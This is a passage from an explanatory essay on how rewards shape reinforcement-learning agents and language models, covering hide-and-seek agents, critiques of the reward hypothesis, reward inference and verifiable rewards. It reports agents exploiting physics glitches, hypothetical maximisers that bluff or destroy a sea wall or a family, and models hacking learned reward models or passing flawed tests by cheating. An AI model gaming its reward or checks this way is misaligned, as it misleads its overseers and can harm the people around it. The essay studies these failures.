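| Seekers use ramps to get into the shelter | About 75 million games later |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 10 million games later |
| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter | After 380 million games in total |
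| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Each strategy changed what the other team had to do to earn the same reward. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, because the competing agents set one another new tasks. The tasks emerged from the competition, but the researchers wrote the reward, which the simulation calculated by checking who could see whom.

Competition also needed less guidance than curiosity, which produced useful behaviour only when somebody chose what was worth exploring. Agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states moved the boxes a lot if a "state" meant only where the boxes were, but much less if it included everything an agent could observe.

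The researchers had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says they did not know the environment supported some of the later strategies. Surfing worked because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent holding on to the box beneath it moved the box too. Some hiders also fled the play area using boxes as shields, and agents exploited other inaccuracies in the physics. The −10 penalty was meant to keep agents within a reasonable space, so even this simple reward included a hand-written rule against unwanted behaviour.

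Baker and colleagues list surfing both as one of the six strategies and as an exploit, and both labels seem fair. The seekers found the hiders, which was the point of the game, but by a method that would fail with real boxes. A more detailed simulation gives agents more to learn from, but it may also contain more mistakes for them to exploit.

The agents' skills transferred only weakly to new tasks. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks in the same kind of world and compared them with agents that had trained with a curiosity reward or started from scratch. Hide-and-seek training helped slightly in three tasks, such as working out the order in which to lock four boxes. But the hide-and-seek agents learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had already learned to build shelters for themselves. The researchers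 suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily.

These results support part of the hypothesis. Fewer strategies appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the layout less between games, which fits the idea that a richer environment demands more ability. But they doubted that this environment would produce any strategies beyond the six, and the mixed results on new tasks fall far short of general intelligence.

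### Why the choice of reward still matters

Silver and colleagues suggest that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". This is a claim about what an agent can do. If rewards for pebbles, food and cleanliness all produce agents that can plan, persuade and build, those abilities do not show which reward an agent is maximising or that the reward was safe to choose.

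A successful pebble collector would be very capable, and it would want pebbles, in the sense that it would do whatever got it more of them. Suppose it lives in a seaside town. If it can only pick up loose stones, it might collect 500 and do little harm. If it can also use heavy machinery, it might break up the sea wall, shape the pieces into 50,000 pebbles, and leave the town to flood. The reward function is the same in both cases and gives the sea wall no value, so a maximiser should sacrifice the whole wall for one extra pebble. AI safety researchers know this problem from the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that uses up everything within reach to make paperclips.

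If the hypothesis is true, a badly chosen reward can produce as much ability as a good one, and some of those abilities would make matters worse. Silver and colleagues list bluffing and hiding information among the social skills that an environment may require, and note that a salesperson learns to adapt what they say to maximise sales. A pebble-collecting agent could use the same skill to get permission for a quarry.

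Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, raises this problem with another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot that receives reward for cleanliness. They expect it to learn to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that it could instead maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. People would have to add constraints to prevent this, and check them again whenever a new pet or child joined the household.

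Silver and colleagues could reply that their robot's reward comes from a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. They also suggest human feedback for goals that people can recognise but not define. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on a person's judgement of what a good kitchen is, and the robot might harm the pets before anyone inspects the kitchen. In the article, they do not say which reward people should choose, but Silver and Sutton take up that question in their later proposal for grounded rewards.

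### Whether reward explains intelligence

Other critics doubt the hypothesis even as an account of ability. Herbert Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is circular, because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then use reward maximisation to explain intelligence. He compares them to the Molière character who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

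The objection works against step 3, but not against everything the hypothesis implies. AlphaZero could have failed to learn good openings from wins and losses alone, so its success was informative. The objection is harder to answer for rich environments in general. If an agent failed to become intelligent in a complicated world, a defender could always say that the world was not rich enough or that the agent was not good enough at maximising reward. Silver and colleagues give no independent measure of how rich an environment has to be.

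Roitblat also argues that reward can only select from what is already available. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. He points out that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way to search possible moves, and a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move. AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns.

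The hide-and-seek agents provide a partial answer. Their designers gave them the ability to move, grab and lock, but not the idea of a shelter, so selection among combinations of simple actions can produce something new. A reader's comment on Roitblat's article adds that nobody believes brains start out blank, because survival and reproduction shaped their inherited structure. Silver and colleagues similarly concede that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has time to learn, and that an artificial agent's designers may have to supply such knowledge. So reward may be enough only for an agent that starts with suitable abilities and knowledge.

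Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), asks whether the hypothesis is about evolution or about learning within a lifetime. If it is about evolution, treated as a process that maximises reproductive success, it is trivial, because evolution has already produced people. If it is about learning within a lifetime, Byrnes thinks it is mostly false, because brains do not learn everything from a single reward.

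Byrnes's first example is a young bird learning to sing. If practising is more rewarding when its song sounds better, a bird that sings badly will stop practising and look for food, even though it needs the practice most. If practising is more rewarding when its song sounds worse, the bird will practise but learn to sing badly. Byrnes says evolution solved this with two rewards. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, while the part that decides whether to practise gets more for worse singing. A bird that planned far enough ahead would practise anyway, to sing better later. The problem therefore arises partly because the bird is a limited learner, like those that Singh and colleagues studied.

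Byrnes also imagines a camper who hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Suppose his whole brain learns to make such bad experiences less likely. He might sensibly stop camping there, but he might also stop opening his eyes when he hears scuttling, or stop recognising spiders. To avoid this wishful thinking, perception has to learn from something other than reward, such as whether its predictions are correct.

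Byrnes anticipates the reply that a system with several learning signals is still a reinforcement learning system, just a more sophisticated one. He did not read the article that way, but parts of it support the reply. Silver and colleagues leave the agent's design open and allow it to learn predictions or use an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal but serves it. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but it also means that the agent's design, rather than its reward, explains much of its intelligence.

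### Whether one number is enough

Byrnes would also give an AI that designs solar panels a separate reward for what it tells people, so that it does not choose its words to advance its design. Others object more generally to combining everything an agent should care about into one number. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites an argument by Vamplew and colleagues that a single reward cannot account for many situations in human intellectual life. Silver and colleagues reply that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as well as different attitudes to risk.

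A weighted combination can fail to favour a balanced option. Suppose a taxi can take three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. A passenger who wants a reasonable amount of each might choose the third. But with a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the routes score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights favours the third. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward solves this problem, because the routes then score 0, 0 and 4.

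A single reward number also makes it harder for an agent to adapt when priorities change. If a self-driving car learned from a reward that combined travel time, comfort, safety and fuel, its designers would have to change the reward and retrain the car after a sharp rise in fuel prices. An agent that had learned about each factor separately could switch to a more suitable policy at once. This is a good practical reason to keep objectives separate, but it does not prove that a single number can't express the goal.

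Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when it can. They call a sequence of observations and actions a history, and treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles that lead to different histories with known probabilities. They prove that a reward which depends only on the agent's latest observation and action, known as a Markov reward, can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

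| Axiom | What it requires | Example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Being unable to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better | A limit on average risk |
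| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of death, however small, for any amount of money |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Wanting lamps of different colours in two rooms |

The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice, which guarantee that some number, the utility, can represent how good each whole history is. An agent could then receive the change in utility as its reward at each step, but calculating that change might require it to remember everything that had happened. The fifth axiom removes this need. It allows the utility u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h to take the form

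u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary from step to step. Suppose a concert is worth 10 more than a film, and taking a train first reduces the difference to 9. The train's factor is 0.9, so if a play is worth 4 more than a lecture, taking the train first must reduce that difference to 3.6.

Psychologists have found many ways people's choices depart from the standard axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave when pursuing goals is separate from the goals themselves. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes the axioms from the theorem's assumptions about what a reward means, and notes that other assumptions still need exploring. So the theorem settles the reward hypothesis only under one precise reading.

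### Goals that a single reward cannot express

The lamp task in the table is a version of one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). An agent visits two rooms in turn and lights a red or a green lamp in each. The only requirement is that the colours differ. Suppose that red and green earn a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second. If both acceptable choices are best, then a + d and b + c both equal the highest possible total, M. The two unacceptable choices earn a + c for red twice and b + d for green twice, which add up to 2M. Since neither can earn more than M, each must earn exactly M. Any reward that makes both acceptable choices best therefore makes the unacceptable ones equally good.

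The problem disappears if the agent's observation in the second room includes the colour it lit in the first. The reward can then be 1 for lighting the other colour. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, but its state records only its position. In such tasks, the designer's description of the situation limits what the reward can express, and a better description can often fix that.

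Constraints on averages are harder to deal with. Hamidi and Deacon argue that they resemble an animal's bodily needs, because a quantity like temperature has lethal limits. A need causes difficulty when it acts as a limit and can't be traded against other things, but merely having several needs does not, since Keramati and Gutkin's drive already combines them into one number. The forager that should toss a coin each morning has such a limit, which violates the independence axiom.

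Suppose going out brings a forager 10 units of food at a risk of 0.2, while staying in brings no food at no risk. The forager wants as much food as possible, but its average risk must not exceed 0.1, so it prefers staying in. Now suppose each option is replaced by a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of staying in. Staying in is unchanged, but the mixture of going out and staying in brings 5 units of food on average at an average risk of 0.1. This is within the limit, so the forager prefers the mixture to staying in. Mixing both options with the same alternative has reversed its preference.

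As with the earlier forager, no ordinary reward makes the coin toss better than both alternatives. Subtracting a penalty for risk from the food therefore fails to express the limit, whatever the size of the penalty:

| Penalty per unit of risk | Going out | Tossing a coin | Staying in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

With a penalty below 50, the forager should always go out, which breaks the limit. With a penalty above 50, it should never go out and gets no food. At exactly 50, it has no reason to prefer the coin toss.

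The designer can avoid this problem if the reward can depend on what the forager did the day before. A penalty of 20 for going out two days in a row makes it best to go out every other day, which again brings an average of 5 units of food at an average risk of 0.1. But the designer has to work out that schedule first, then reward the forager for following it. The reward no longer expresses the limit on risk, and if the risk of going out rose to 0.3, the same schedule would exceed that limit.

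It is less clear that animals have goals of this kind. An animal that placed a very high value on its survival would still trade food against risk, as it would under an ordinary reward, but might appear to keep to a limit. Hamidi and Deacon show that such a limit cannot be an ordinary reward, but not that animals follow one.

Most failures of hand-written rewards do not come from these limits. A reward could have expressed the aim of finishing the CoastRunners race quickly, but OpenAI's researchers used the game's points. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient method for constructing a reward from preferences that satisfy their axioms, and Abel and colleagues give one for tasks in a small, fully known environment. Both methods require someone who already knows what they want in enough detail.

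Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know exactly which environment the agent will face to be sure of writing the right reward, and nobody is likely to know that in a world complex enough to demand every kind of intelligence.

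## Inferring rewards from a world that people have arranged

A designer who cannot foresee an agent's environment can still use what people have already done there. People have lived and worked for years in most places a household robot might go, putting things where they want them and taking care not to break them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, propose that a robot should look at its surroundings when it first arrives and work out what people must have wanted for things to end up that way.

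Inferring rewards from a world that people have arranged is most useful for preferences they forget to mention. A reward function usually covers the task and omits the much larger number of things the robot should leave alone. People overlook these things because their surroundings are already the way they like them.

Here, a program infers a reward function from evidence in the environment, which does not supply a reward directly as a game supplies a score.

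### An unbroken vase

In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. A fragile vase stands in the way, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and if she had not cared about the vase, it would probably be broken by now.

To calculate this, Shah and colleagues describe each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. A candidate reward function gives each feature a weight, and θ stands for all the weights together. They assume that Alice acts almost at random when her choice makes little difference to her total reward, and nearly always picks the best action when it makes a large difference. The probability of finding the room in its observed state, s₀, is then

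p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(h | θ), over all histories h that end in s₀.

A history is one complete sequence of states and actions. Its probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each action Alice takes and of each change of state that follows.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room twice. Each time she could go straight through the vase, or around it to the left or right. Two candidate reward functions predict different choices:

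| Candidate reward | Straight through | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice does not care about the vase | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice dislikes broken vases | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Four histories leave the vase intact: left twice, right twice, left then right, and right then left. If Alice does not care, each has a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the total is 0.25. If she dislikes broken vases, each has a probability of 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.2401, and the total is about 0.96. A robot that first thought the two candidates equally likely should now be 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.25) = 79 percent confident that she dislikes broken vases. After ten crossings, the totals would be 0.001 and 0.82, and its confidence would be 99.9 percent.

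Shah and colleagues' method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), searches for the weights that make the observed state most probable, with a bias towards small weights. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times the reward Alice wrote, where λ is a number the researchers tune.

### Trains, apples and batteries

The researchers compared RLSP with three alternatives in small grid worlds. One robot followed the written reward literally, one also lost reward for changing any of the features it first observed, and one lost reward for making states harder to reach, as breaking a vase does.

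| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train running on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect, with no written reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, mentioned in the written reward | Succeeds | Depends on the penalty's size | Depends on the penalty's size | Succeeds |
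| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted. In the apple test, the RLSP robot found two apples in a basket near some trees and inferred that it should pick more. In the battery tests, one of two batteries was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since that would explain the missing battery almost as well, but this mistake did no harm.

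RLSP failed in the last test because Alice had no reason to go near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so both candidates predicted an intact vase equally well and the robot learned nothing from seeing one. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started. It then had to consider histories in which she started at the purple door and would have had to avoid the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she cared about it.

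These tests show that the idea can work, but the researchers built them for that purpose. They gave the robot the list of features and complete knowledge of how each world works. A robot whose list did not include broken vases could not have inferred anything about them.

### From grid worlds to simulated robots

Adding up every possible history is feasible only in tiny worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, sample possible histories instead. Their method, Deep RLSP, trains one network to guess which action led to a given state and another to guess what the state was before that action. It then repeats three steps:

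1. Start from the observed state and simulate backwards to produce a possible past.
2. Return to the beginning of that past and simulate forwards, using a policy trained on the current guess at the reward.
3. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the backward simulation, and lower the weights of those more common in the forward one.

Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. The forward simulation will break it, but the backward one cannot, because it has to end with the vase intact. The third step therefore makes intact vases more rewarding.

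Deep RLSP also learns its own features, mostly from recordings of random movement. It still needs some restriction on the reward function, because too many reward functions are consistent with a single state. Without a restriction, it might infer a reward function that gives 1 for the exact state it observed and 0 for everything else.

No people took part in the experiments. Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward for each simulated body, took snapshots of it in action, and gave only the snapshots to Deep RLSP. They also tried a much simpler method, which ignores the past and rewards the agent for resembling the average snapshot. The table gives average scores on the true reward over three runs, with ten snapshots:

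| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resembling the snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Hopping, where a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 |
| Hopping, where a fall costs points | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 |

The pendulum runs varied so much that the average probably reflects one success and two failures. The hopper hopped but kept falling over, which explains the gap between the last two rows.

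The simple method's success suggests that the running tasks are a weak test of simulating the past. Each snapshot includes the speed of the body's joints, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already contains most of the information needed to run. Simulating the past mattered more for less obvious skills. From one snapshot of a cheetah balanced on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move forward in small jumps, though it sometimes fell on its back. The simple method produced nothing similar. Leaping was harder to infer because a snapshot of a cheetah in mid-air does not show how it took off, and Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots to match the original leap fairly closely.

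The backward simulations covered at most ten steps. Lindner and colleagues tried up to 30, but small errors built up and the results got worse. Someone's reasons for arranging a kitchen a certain way go back much further.

### A written reward as evidence

A reward function is also something a person made. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat it as evidence of what its designer wants and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. They compare this to ordinary conversation, where someone who says that some of the apples are red usually means that not all of them are, because otherwise they would have said "all".

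In their example, a designer expects her robot to drive over grass and dirt. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, then tests it on land with no lava. The robot later comes across lava. The reward function gives no sensible value for lava, so a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into it.

The researchers assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

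P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V),

where w̃ is the written reward, w\* is the one she really has in mind, M̃ is the training environment, and V is how much of w\* a robot would collect there on average if it followed w̃. The number β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each possible w\*, given what she wrote.

There was no lava in training, so V is the same whatever the robot assumes she thinks of lava. What she wrote is therefore no evidence about her view of lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain as before. Suppose it considers three equally likely values for crossing a patch of lava. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot can take a four-step shortcut with one patch of lava or an eight-step detour without any.

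| Value of crossing lava | Total for the shortcut | Total for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |

The shortcut averages −4, so a robot that maximises the average will still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case instead. The worst case is −14 for the shortcut and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

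In simulated maps with 5 percent lava, this robot entered lava substantially less often than one that followed the written reward literally. The same was true in a harder version, where the robot received 50 raw measurements of the ground, none of which was a label for lava. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on a program that sorted the ground into known types, because the program could classify lava as the target.

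Another test used two sensors that agreed during training. Later, some lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The researchers compare this to the boat race, where points and winning might go together when someone chooses the reward but not later. In CoastRunners, however, the reward failed in the same game that OpenAI's researchers had chosen it for. A robot that assumed they had chosen well for that game would treat going in circles as evidence of what they wanted.

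The method therefore depends on a designer who is roughly competent in the training environment. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must also know, among other things, the options she chose from and how a robot would behave under each. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes her job easier by letting her write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as separate observations of the true reward. This assumes that one reward can serve all the environments, which Abel and colleagues proved is not always true. Researchers still use the idea of an unknown true reward behind a written proxy, for example in the theory of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

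In Singh and colleagues' work, the designer chose a reward to compensate for the learner's limitations, whereas in inverse reward design the robot has to compensate for the designer's.

Language models have changed the lava example somewhat. In the text gridworlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, models recognised tiles marked "L" as lava even though nobody had explained the symbols. But in a world that tests whether agents cope with a changed layout, GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, averaged −34 when the best possible score was about 40. It tried to avoid lava but could not reliably locate it. In one run, it moved up into lava because it wrongly concluded that it was in line with the safe gap.

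### Evidence and signals

An agent can treat the same object as a signal to maximise or as evidence about preferences, and these can call for different behaviour. If the cleaning robot is rewarded for sucking up dust, it gains by tipping dust out and sucking it up again. If it instead treats the clean floor it found on arrival as evidence that its owner likes clean floors, it gains nothing by tipping dust out, because this doesn't change what the owner did before it arrived.

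That protection lasts only while the evidence predates the robot. If the robot repeated the inference every evening and attributed everything it saw to its owner, it would start to mistake its own errors for her preferences. For example, if it broke a vase on Monday, on Tuesday it would take the broken vase as evidence that she did not mind broken vases.

Unlike a single reward number, evidence can also leave the robot uncertain about the right reward. Inverse reward design uses this uncertainty to avoid lava. The main version of RLSP discards it by choosing one best set of weights, and the robot then maximises the resulting reward like any other. The robot can therefore exploit errors in the inference. Lindner and colleagues trained new policies at length on the rewards inferred for balancing and leaping. With the balancing reward, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips, and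 with the leaping reward it jumped erratically. Policies trained only briefly on those rewards had done much better.

An inferred reward would also be of little use as the robot's only goal. RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards the state in which the robot finds the room, so that state is very likely to get the highest reward, and the robot will usually do nothing if it is allowed to. Alice presumably bought the robot because she wanted something to change, so the inferred reward and her instructions will often conflict. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two together with a weight of λ is a crude compromise. They suggest that the robot could instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants.

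### What people chose and what they put up with

Lindner and colleagues give the example of a room that is messy because its owner, Bob, is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumed Bob had arranged the room to his liking would conclude that he did not mind the mess, and might leave it alone. Simulating the past helps only if the simulation includes the limits on what Bob could do. RLSP can infer that Alice did not choose the toy train's position because its model of the environment includes the train moving by itself. To avoid treating Bob's mess as his preference, it would also have to model his working hours.

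RLSP can also make the opposite mistake and miss something people care about. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer this preference. Shah and colleagues reply that this hardly matters for a household robot, but accept that it may matter for more capable systems.

Even deliberate choices can mislead an observer about what people want. Someone who keeps tomatoes in the fridge may like them cold, or may wrongly believe that they taste better that way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models such false beliefs and biases, and finds that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. People asked to explain the same actions also gave a range of explanations. A shared home adds another difficulty because its state is a compromise between several people, while both versions of RLSP assume there is only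 one.

The robot also has to assume how long people have been at work. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, since one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it becomes more confident about the vase but wrongly concludes that people did not want the apples much, because they collected only two in 100 steps. An unfinished plan can cause a similar mistake, such as inferring from the scaffolding around a house that the owners like scaffolding.

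Shah and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this. In their tests, assuming the wrong time span at worst left the robot behaving much as it would have under the written reward alone, and a robot that overestimated the span still learned well what not to do. Knowing the starting state mattered little too, since treating every possible one as equally likely usually worked. They caution that these results may be specific to grid worlds.

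Inverse reward design can instead make a robot too cautious. A robot that avoids whatever its designer did not consider will avoid lava, but also an unexpected pot of gold. If the unfamiliar patch were gold worth +10, the totals for the shortcut and the detour would be the same, and the robot would still go around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this. In both methods, the proposed remedy for ambiguous evidence is to consult the person again, much as later proposals adjust a reward using feedback from its user.

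### Tidying up for real people

More recent evidence comes from arrangements made by real people. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 online workers to arrange household objects in simulated fridges, pantries and other storage places. Each worker arranged the same place six times. A program then received five of these arrangements and part of the sixth, and had to place the remaining objects where that worker had.

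The best method used a language model to summarise the earlier arrangements, allowing for objects that a person was happy to keep in several places. It put 59 percent of objects in the right place. A method given only the partly finished arrangement, which is closest to inferring preferences from a single state, was right for 37 percent of objects in familiar kinds of places and 31 percent in unfamiliar ones. Part of that gap may come from the language model's general knowledge, since the weaker method did not use a language model.

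These figures may understate how acceptable the results were, because 108 people who judged some of the arrangements tolerated most variations. But stray objects, such as a mug left in the fridge, easily misled the best method. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) attributes arrangements to a mixture of practicality, habit, common sense and which objects seem to belong together. A mug's position could reflect any of these, which suggests why arrangements are hard to interpret. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) addresses a similar ambiguity by giving a robot several demonstrations, because no single one determines which preference matters for the current instruction.

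An agent also has to look for the evidence. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 language models as assistants on a simulated phone. Each of the 205 requests had unstated requirements that the agent could discover. In one, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's earphones. The agent should notice that the phone sends different sound to each ear, and that the user's balance setting makes one side much louder.

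The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of cases. The score is low partly because the researchers kept only requests on which at least one leading model had failed. Newer models have since appeared. The kinds of failure are more informative than the score. Agents often acted without checking things like the user's calendar, or changed a setting without finding out whether the change should be temporary. They also could not ask the user, which in many of these cases would have been the easiest way to find out.

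## Program tests and proof checkers as rewards for language models

For some tasks, a computer can check the result directly by comparing an answer with a known solution, running a program's tests or verifying every step of a proof. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, reasoning models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen learned from verifiable rewards.

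A single rule, such as a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them, can be used for millions of problems. This partly answers Mathewson's complaint that people have to write a new reward function for every environment. But each problem still needs its own answer, tests or formal statement, which a person or an automated process has to supply.

### One update from four answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its policy gives each possible next token a probability. Training with verifiable rewards repeats these steps:

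1. Pick a problem and have the model write several answers to it.
2. Run the check on each answer to get its reward.
3. Compare each reward with the average for the group.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards become less likely.

A common version, group relative policy optimisation, calculates an advantage for each answer:

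Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Older methods train a second network to predict how well the model should do. Here the group's average takes its place.

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, whose answer is 408. The model gets a reward of 1 for the right answer and another 1 for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer.

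| Answer | Result | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, with reasoning marked | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 398, with reasoning marked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 418, with reasoning marked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 400, with no reasoning marked | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The update makes every token of the first answer more likely, including those in any unnecessary reasoning steps, and every token of the last answer less likely. The middle two answers have no effect. To keep training stable, the method limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

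If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model sometimes gets right. When exactly one answer in a group of n passes a pass-or-fail check, its advantage is √(n − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of sixteen. A rare success is therefore reinforced strongly. This helps if the answer contains a good idea, but an answer that exploits a flaw in the check is reinforced just as strongly. If a problem has a faulty test that no honest answer can pass, only answers that cheat are reinforced.

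### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned in this way. The company started with a language model that had only learned to predict text, then trained it on mathematics, programming and logic. The model produced 16 answers to each question and received equally weighted rewards for accuracy and format. A rule compared mathematical answers with the known results, and a compiler ran the programs against tests.

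Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human contestant. Combining several answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7 percent. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step. Like AlphaZero's openings, these skills were not rewarded directly, because the reward did not depend on how the model reasoned.

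However, the model could already solve some of the problems before this training, and the text it had learned from contained a lot of mathematics and code. The researchers conclude that such models already have much of the potential, and that hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power bring it out. This fits Roitblat's objection that reward can only select from what is already available.

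R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, since nothing in its reward discouraged that. For the next model, R1, the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made R1's reasoning easier to read but its task performance slightly worse. Sony's designers had also added to their racing agent's reward to correct unwanted behavior.

DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning tasks without learned reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, because it had found that language models learn to exploit them during long training. Helpfulness and safety have no simple check, so DeepSeek used learned reward models for those, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. It found that longer training with a preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking. This suggests that models are less likely to exploit fixed rules than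 learned scores during long training, though a rule can still be wrong.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof has a stricter check because it writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Given the current assumptions and what remains to be proved, it chooses a tactic, a small command that advances the proof.

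The agent receives −1 for each tactic until Lean has verified a complete proof or time runs out. A proof of 12 tactics earns −12 and a proof of 7 earns −7, so the agent has a reason to look for short proofs. If a proof splits into two parts that need 3 and 8 tactics, they count as −8 rather than −11. The researchers chose this rule because it encourages the agent to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

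AlphaProof first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps taken from human proofs. It then needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into around 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Even a bad translation was useful practice, because it was still a precise statement.

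When the researchers tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand to make sure the translations were faithful. Four of these problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For those, another language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. It proved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days, much longer than contestants get. Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42 points, the first time an AI system had reached medal level.

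### What each check leaves open

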